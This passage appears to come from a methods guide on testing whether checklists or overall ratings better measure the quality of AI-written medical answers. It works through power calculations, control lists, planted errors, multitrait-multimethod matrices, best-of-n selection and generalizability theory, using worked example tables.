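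Yang and colleagues had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Fifty-one lawyers judged these answers, either with expert-written checklists or by comparing pairs. Comparisons favoured the answer of higher intended quality 66.9 per cent of the time, while checklist scores did so 54.2 per cent of the time. However, the answers intended to be better were usually longer. After a further experiment that reversed which answer was longer, Yang and colleagues estimated that length was associated with about two-thirds of the comparisons' lead over chance. The lawyers may have used length as a shortcut, or thoroughness may be part of good legal work. A team that creates its own quality levels should keep the answers about equally long.

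### How many answers the study needs

Suppose the checklist only reduces random error, and raises one nurse's validity from .63 to .77 as in the earlier table. The method in Stata's *power twocorrelations*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the number of answers needed to detect this if each protocol has its own set of answers. Each correlation r first becomes

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

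The number of answers in each arm of the study is then

n = 3 + 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / (z₁ − z₂))².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The calculation below uses the unrounded validities.

| Validities | z values | Difference | Answers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| .7746 and .6325 | 1.0317 and .7455 | .2862 | 195 |
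| .8367 and .8000 | 1.2099 and 1.0986 | .1113 | 1,270 |

The bottom row is for a checklist with a real gain, whose validity is .84 when its reliability alone would predict .80. Because of rounding, starting from exactly .84 would give about 1,050 answers instead of 1,270. Even 1,270 is optimistic, because the .80 is predicted from other estimates that have errors. A small team can therefore detect a large change in accuracy, but usually can't show that a good checklist does slightly more than reduce noise.

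Rating the same answers under both protocols takes less work, especially because the pharmacists then have fewer answers to check. Both correlations involve the same criterion scores, so comparing them requires a different test. García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, compared ten such tests and found five inadvisable because their false-positive rates were far from the intended 5 per cent. The free software *cocor* can compare correlations of this kind. By one of the formulas in García-Pérez, if ratings from the two protocols correlate .49, the team would need about 150 answers in total with a perfect criterion. With a criterion reliability of .90, it needs about 190, so this study uses 200.

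These formulas assume that every rating is independent. If a few nurses rate most of the answers, the same habits affect many ratings, so the study needs more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for these habits raised the ideal number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one data set and from 9 to 20 in another.

### Comparing true-score correlations

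The team calculates reliability from nurses who used the same protocol, and validity from one nurse's scores and the pharmacists' average.

| | Overall rating | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | .45 | .75 |
| Validity | .60 | .60 |
| True-score correlation | .60 / √(.45 × .90) = .94 | .60 / √(.75 × .90) = .73 |

If the checklist had only reduced random error, the true-score correlation would have stayed at .94 and validity would have risen to .60 × √(.75/.45), or .77. A higher true-score correlation would have suggested better coverage. Instead, it fell, which suggests that nurses using the checklist share more mistakes, notice less, or both. Schmidt and Zimmerman made the same comparison for job interviews.

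This test fails if the criterion contains the same errors as the ratings. Corrected correlations are also unstable, so the team should recalculate the difference on many random resamples of the answers to see how much it varies.

### Spending the same time on overall ratings

In this study, a checklist takes six minutes and an overall rating takes two, so the fair comparison is between one nurse with a checklist and the average of three nurses without one. The average of three has a validity of .75 and the checklist has a validity of .60, so three overall ratings are a better use of the six minutes.

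A rating can be quick for bad reasons. The lawyers studied by Yang and colleagues took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes per checklist, but the comparisons may have been faster partly because the lawyers favoured the longer answer. Finding three nurses may also be harder than getting six minutes of one nurse's time, and the checklist takes time to write.

### A control checklist

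Nurses may judge better with a checklist only because it makes them read slowly. To test this, the team gives some nurses ten irrelevant items of similar length, drawn at random from checklists for other medical questions. The total score on an irrelevant list will predict quality badly, so the team compares the overall ratings nurses give after finishing each list.

| Before the overall rating | Reliability | Validity |
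|---|---|---|
| No list | .45 | .60 |
| Control list | .47 | .61 |
| Real checklist | .62 | .58 |

Only the real checklist raised agreement, so its content must have caused the increase, not the extra time. But it didn't help nurses judge the answers more accurately. If both lists had raised accuracy equally, the likely cause would have been slower reading, and the team could have asked nurses to take more time instead of writing a checklist.

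A model judge also needs a control. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gave a model judge a source document from a different item. The judge flagged more text, and some of the extra flags hit real errors by chance. Without that control, these extra catches could have been mistaken for better judgement. Han and Kim's rewriting of undisputed clauses served a similar purpose.

The control is uninformative if raters ignore the items. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of HealthBench items and found that a model judge kept its original verdict in 68 to 83 per cent of cases. Such a judge would give much the same verdicts with a random checklist as with a real one. The team can test whether raters are ignoring the items by including a few with obvious answers. People do seem to follow the list, since their accuracy in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues depended on who had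 written it.

### Whether overall ratings add information

If the checklist covers everything that matters, overall ratings should tell the team little more about an answer's quality. The team fits a regression:

predicted quality = a + b₁ × checklist total + b₂ × average overall rating

It uses one nurse's checklist total and the average overall rating from the three nurses who had no list.

| Information used | Validity |
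|---|---|
| One checklist | .60 |
| Two checklists, averaged | .64 |
| One checklist and three overall ratings | .80 |

Adding a second checklist takes the same six minutes as adding three overall ratings, so it shows how much of the gain could come from averaging out random error. In this case, even an unlimited number of checklists would reach only .69, so the overall ratings must contain something relevant that the checklist leaves out.

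A preference that nurses and pharmacists share, such as for long answers, could produce the same result. The team can check for this by planting errors that don't change an answer's length, because a preference for long answers can't help anyone find them. The team should also fit the weights on half the answers and calculate validity on the other half, because a regression fits its own data better than it fits new data.

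### Missed errors and false alarms

Nurses also say whether each answer is safe to send to a patient. After the ratings are in, the doctor sorts the planted errors by whether a checklist item covers them.

| | Overall rating | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Covered errors missed | 16 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Uncovered errors missed | 27 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| Sound answers rejected | 15 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

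The checklist helps nurses find the errors it covers but makes them more likely to miss the others. These effects nearly cancel out in total accuracy, which is 71 per cent with overall ratings and 72 per cent with the checklist. The team could fix this by adding items if the missed errors are of a few common kinds, but if they are all different, no list of reasonable length will cover them.

False alarms need their own check, because an answer without a planted error may still contain a natural one. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used separate samples to test an AI system that looks for mistakes in research papers. People checked the system's flags on 60 published papers to see how many were correct. To measure how many errors the system missed, the study used 90 errors planted in 15 papers. In the nurses' study, the pharmacists examine each rejected answer to see whether the nurse was right.

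The balance between the two kinds of mistake also depends on how strict the raters are. Nurses who reject more answers will miss fewer errors under any protocol, so one protocol is clearly better than another only if it reduces one kind of mistake without increasing the other. Asgari and colleagues report both rates for the same reason.

### Do the items measure different things?

A ten-item checklist may measure only one or two qualities. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring several qualities by several methods and correlating all the results. It treated reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones.

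The team divides the checklist into items on accuracy, coverage and clarity, and the pharmacists score the same qualities. The table shows the correlations between the checklist scores and the pharmacists' scores.

| Nurses' checklist items | Pharmacists: accuracy | Pharmacists: coverage | Pharmacists: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | .25 | .40 | .30 |
| Coverage | .30 | .55 | .25 |
| Clarity | .20 | .25 | .50 |

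Within the checklist, accuracy correlates .70 with coverage and .35 with clarity, and coverage correlates .30 with clarity.

Under Campbell and Fiske's rules, measures of the same quality by two different methods should correlate well above zero. They should correlate more strongly than either does with a different quality measured by the other method, and more strongly than different qualities measured by the same method. The qualities should also relate to one another in much the same pattern whichever method is used.

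Clarity passes the comparisons. The coverage items agree well with the pharmacists' coverage scores, but they correlate even more strongly with the checklist's accuracy items. The accuracy items do badly because they correlate more strongly with the pharmacists' coverage scores (.40) than with their accuracy scores (.25). An item like "a starting dose" would produce this pattern.

Weak results are common. In one study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy, honesty, poise and drive. The correlations among the four ratings (.63 to .78) were nearly as high as the ratings' reliabilities (.74 to .89), but the ratings correlated only .10 to .16 with a word-association test of the same qualities. The children had mostly recorded one general impression of each classmate, as examiners do under the halo effect.

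Researchers should report each comparison separately. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) ran 360 tests of this kind on measures of personality in AI-simulated users. Correlations between measures of the same trait were significantly above zero in 99 per cent of the tests, but only 68 per cent also passed both comparisons with other traits.

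The matrix is misleading when the methods are less independent than they look. If nurses and pharmacists had learned the same outdated dose, their accuracy scores would agree. Low reliability can also make good items look irrelevant. Marsh et al. extend the approach with latent correlations, which allow for random error.

### Choosing the best of many answers

Training favours the answers with the highest scores, so scoring errors among those answers matter more than a correlation across all answers suggests. The team can check for such errors without training a model. An AI model writes 64 answers to each of 400 questions, and a model judge scores them all with the checklist. For each question, pharmacists who don't see the checklist then compare the top-scoring answer with a random one from the same set, without knowing which is which. The team repeats the test with fewer answers per question.

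| Answers to choose from | Checklist score of the chosen answer | Pharmacists prefer it to a random answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 57% |
| 16 | 91% | 54% |
| 64 | 96% | 43% |

If answers were chosen at random, the pharmacists would prefer the chosen one 50 per cent of the time, with a margin of error of about 5 points for 400 questions. Using the checklist lightly improves the chosen answers, but choosing only the highest-scoring answers makes them worse. If the checklist measured quality well, the pharmacists' preference for the chosen answer would have kept rising or levelled off.

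The fault could also lie with the judge. The team could check this by asking stronger models to mark the top-scoring answers with the same checklist, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. Polish or length can also mislead blind judges, so the pharmacists should check the facts before choosing. A good result doesn't guarantee safe training, because training can produce kinds of answers that were not among the original 64.

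Given these results, the team should not switch to the current checklist. It could rewrite the dose item to require a safe dose, add items for the common errors that nurses missed, and keep the overall ratings. It would then have to repeat the study with new planted errors, because whoever writes the new items would know the old errors.

### Error that all raters share

Generalizability theory is a more detailed way to study reliability. Researchers use it to estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from each source, such as the answer, the rater or the day. They can then decide whether, for example, to add raters or have the same people rate again.

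Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, demonstrates it on simulated data. Three AI models scored 120 written requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each. Repeated runs with the same model and wording agreed almost perfectly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about .93. But the models ranked the requests differently, which accounted for 9.5 per cent of the variance, and this never shows up when one model repeats itself. For scores meant to hold across models and wordings, the relevant coefficient is:

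generalizability = variance between answers / (variance between answers + error that changes their ranking)

| Scores averaged | Generalizability |
|---|---|
| One model, one wording, one run | .74 |
| One model, one wording, five runs | .78 |
| One model, four wordings, one run | .84 |
| Two models, two wordings, one run | .88 |

Four scores from different models and wordings were therefore worth more than five from the same model. A developer deciding whether to add runs or judges could save a lot of money with this calculation.

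Kishore had also built a preference for longer requests into every model's scores. The analysis counted that preference as real variance between answers, because it raised the same answers' scores whichever model or wording was used. In the three-part model of variance, generalizability theory divides E into smaller pieces but leaves T and S together. Agreement with human raters was high, at .88, and did not reveal the preference. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of each request. The models gave an extra .23 points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for each standard deviation of length.

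That check works only for a bias that someone suspects and that the human raters don't share to the same degree. The nurses' team could run it for length, confidence and formatting, but not for a fault it hadn't thought of.

### When no criterion exists

Experts with unlimited time would still disagree on many judgements, such as which of two poems is better. Even then, a team can often test part of raters' judgement by planting a clear fault, such as a missing stanza or a contradiction, and seeing whether they notice it. This can reveal that a checklist distracts raters from obvious problems.

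Experts can also review the checklist itself. A common measure is the content validity ratio:

(experts who call the item essential − half the panel) / half the panel

If four of five experts call an item essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or .6. Aich and colleagues also mixed in decoys, including vague statements about quality and items from a related subject. If reviewers rate the decoys as highly as the real items, their approval of the real items is weak evidence that those items are good.

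This kind of review is poor at finding gaps. When Aich and colleagues deleted half the items from expert-written checklists, the average ratio for the remaining items held up, because each of those items was still relevant. A human panel that judged items one at a time would have the same problem as their simulated panel. It is better to have experts write down what a good answer needs before they see the checklist, then look for anything the checklist is missing.

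Researchers can also have two people write checklists separately and compare the resulting scores. Suppose two nurses' scores correlate at .75 when they use the same checklist but only .45 when they use different ones. About 30 per cent of the variance in scores is then specific to the checklist used. Some of that variance may be useful, since each author may have thought of something the other missed. But a team that reported only the .75 would overstate how far the nurses agreed about the answers themselves. Even .45 may be too high, because both authors could have forgotten to ask whether the dose was safe.
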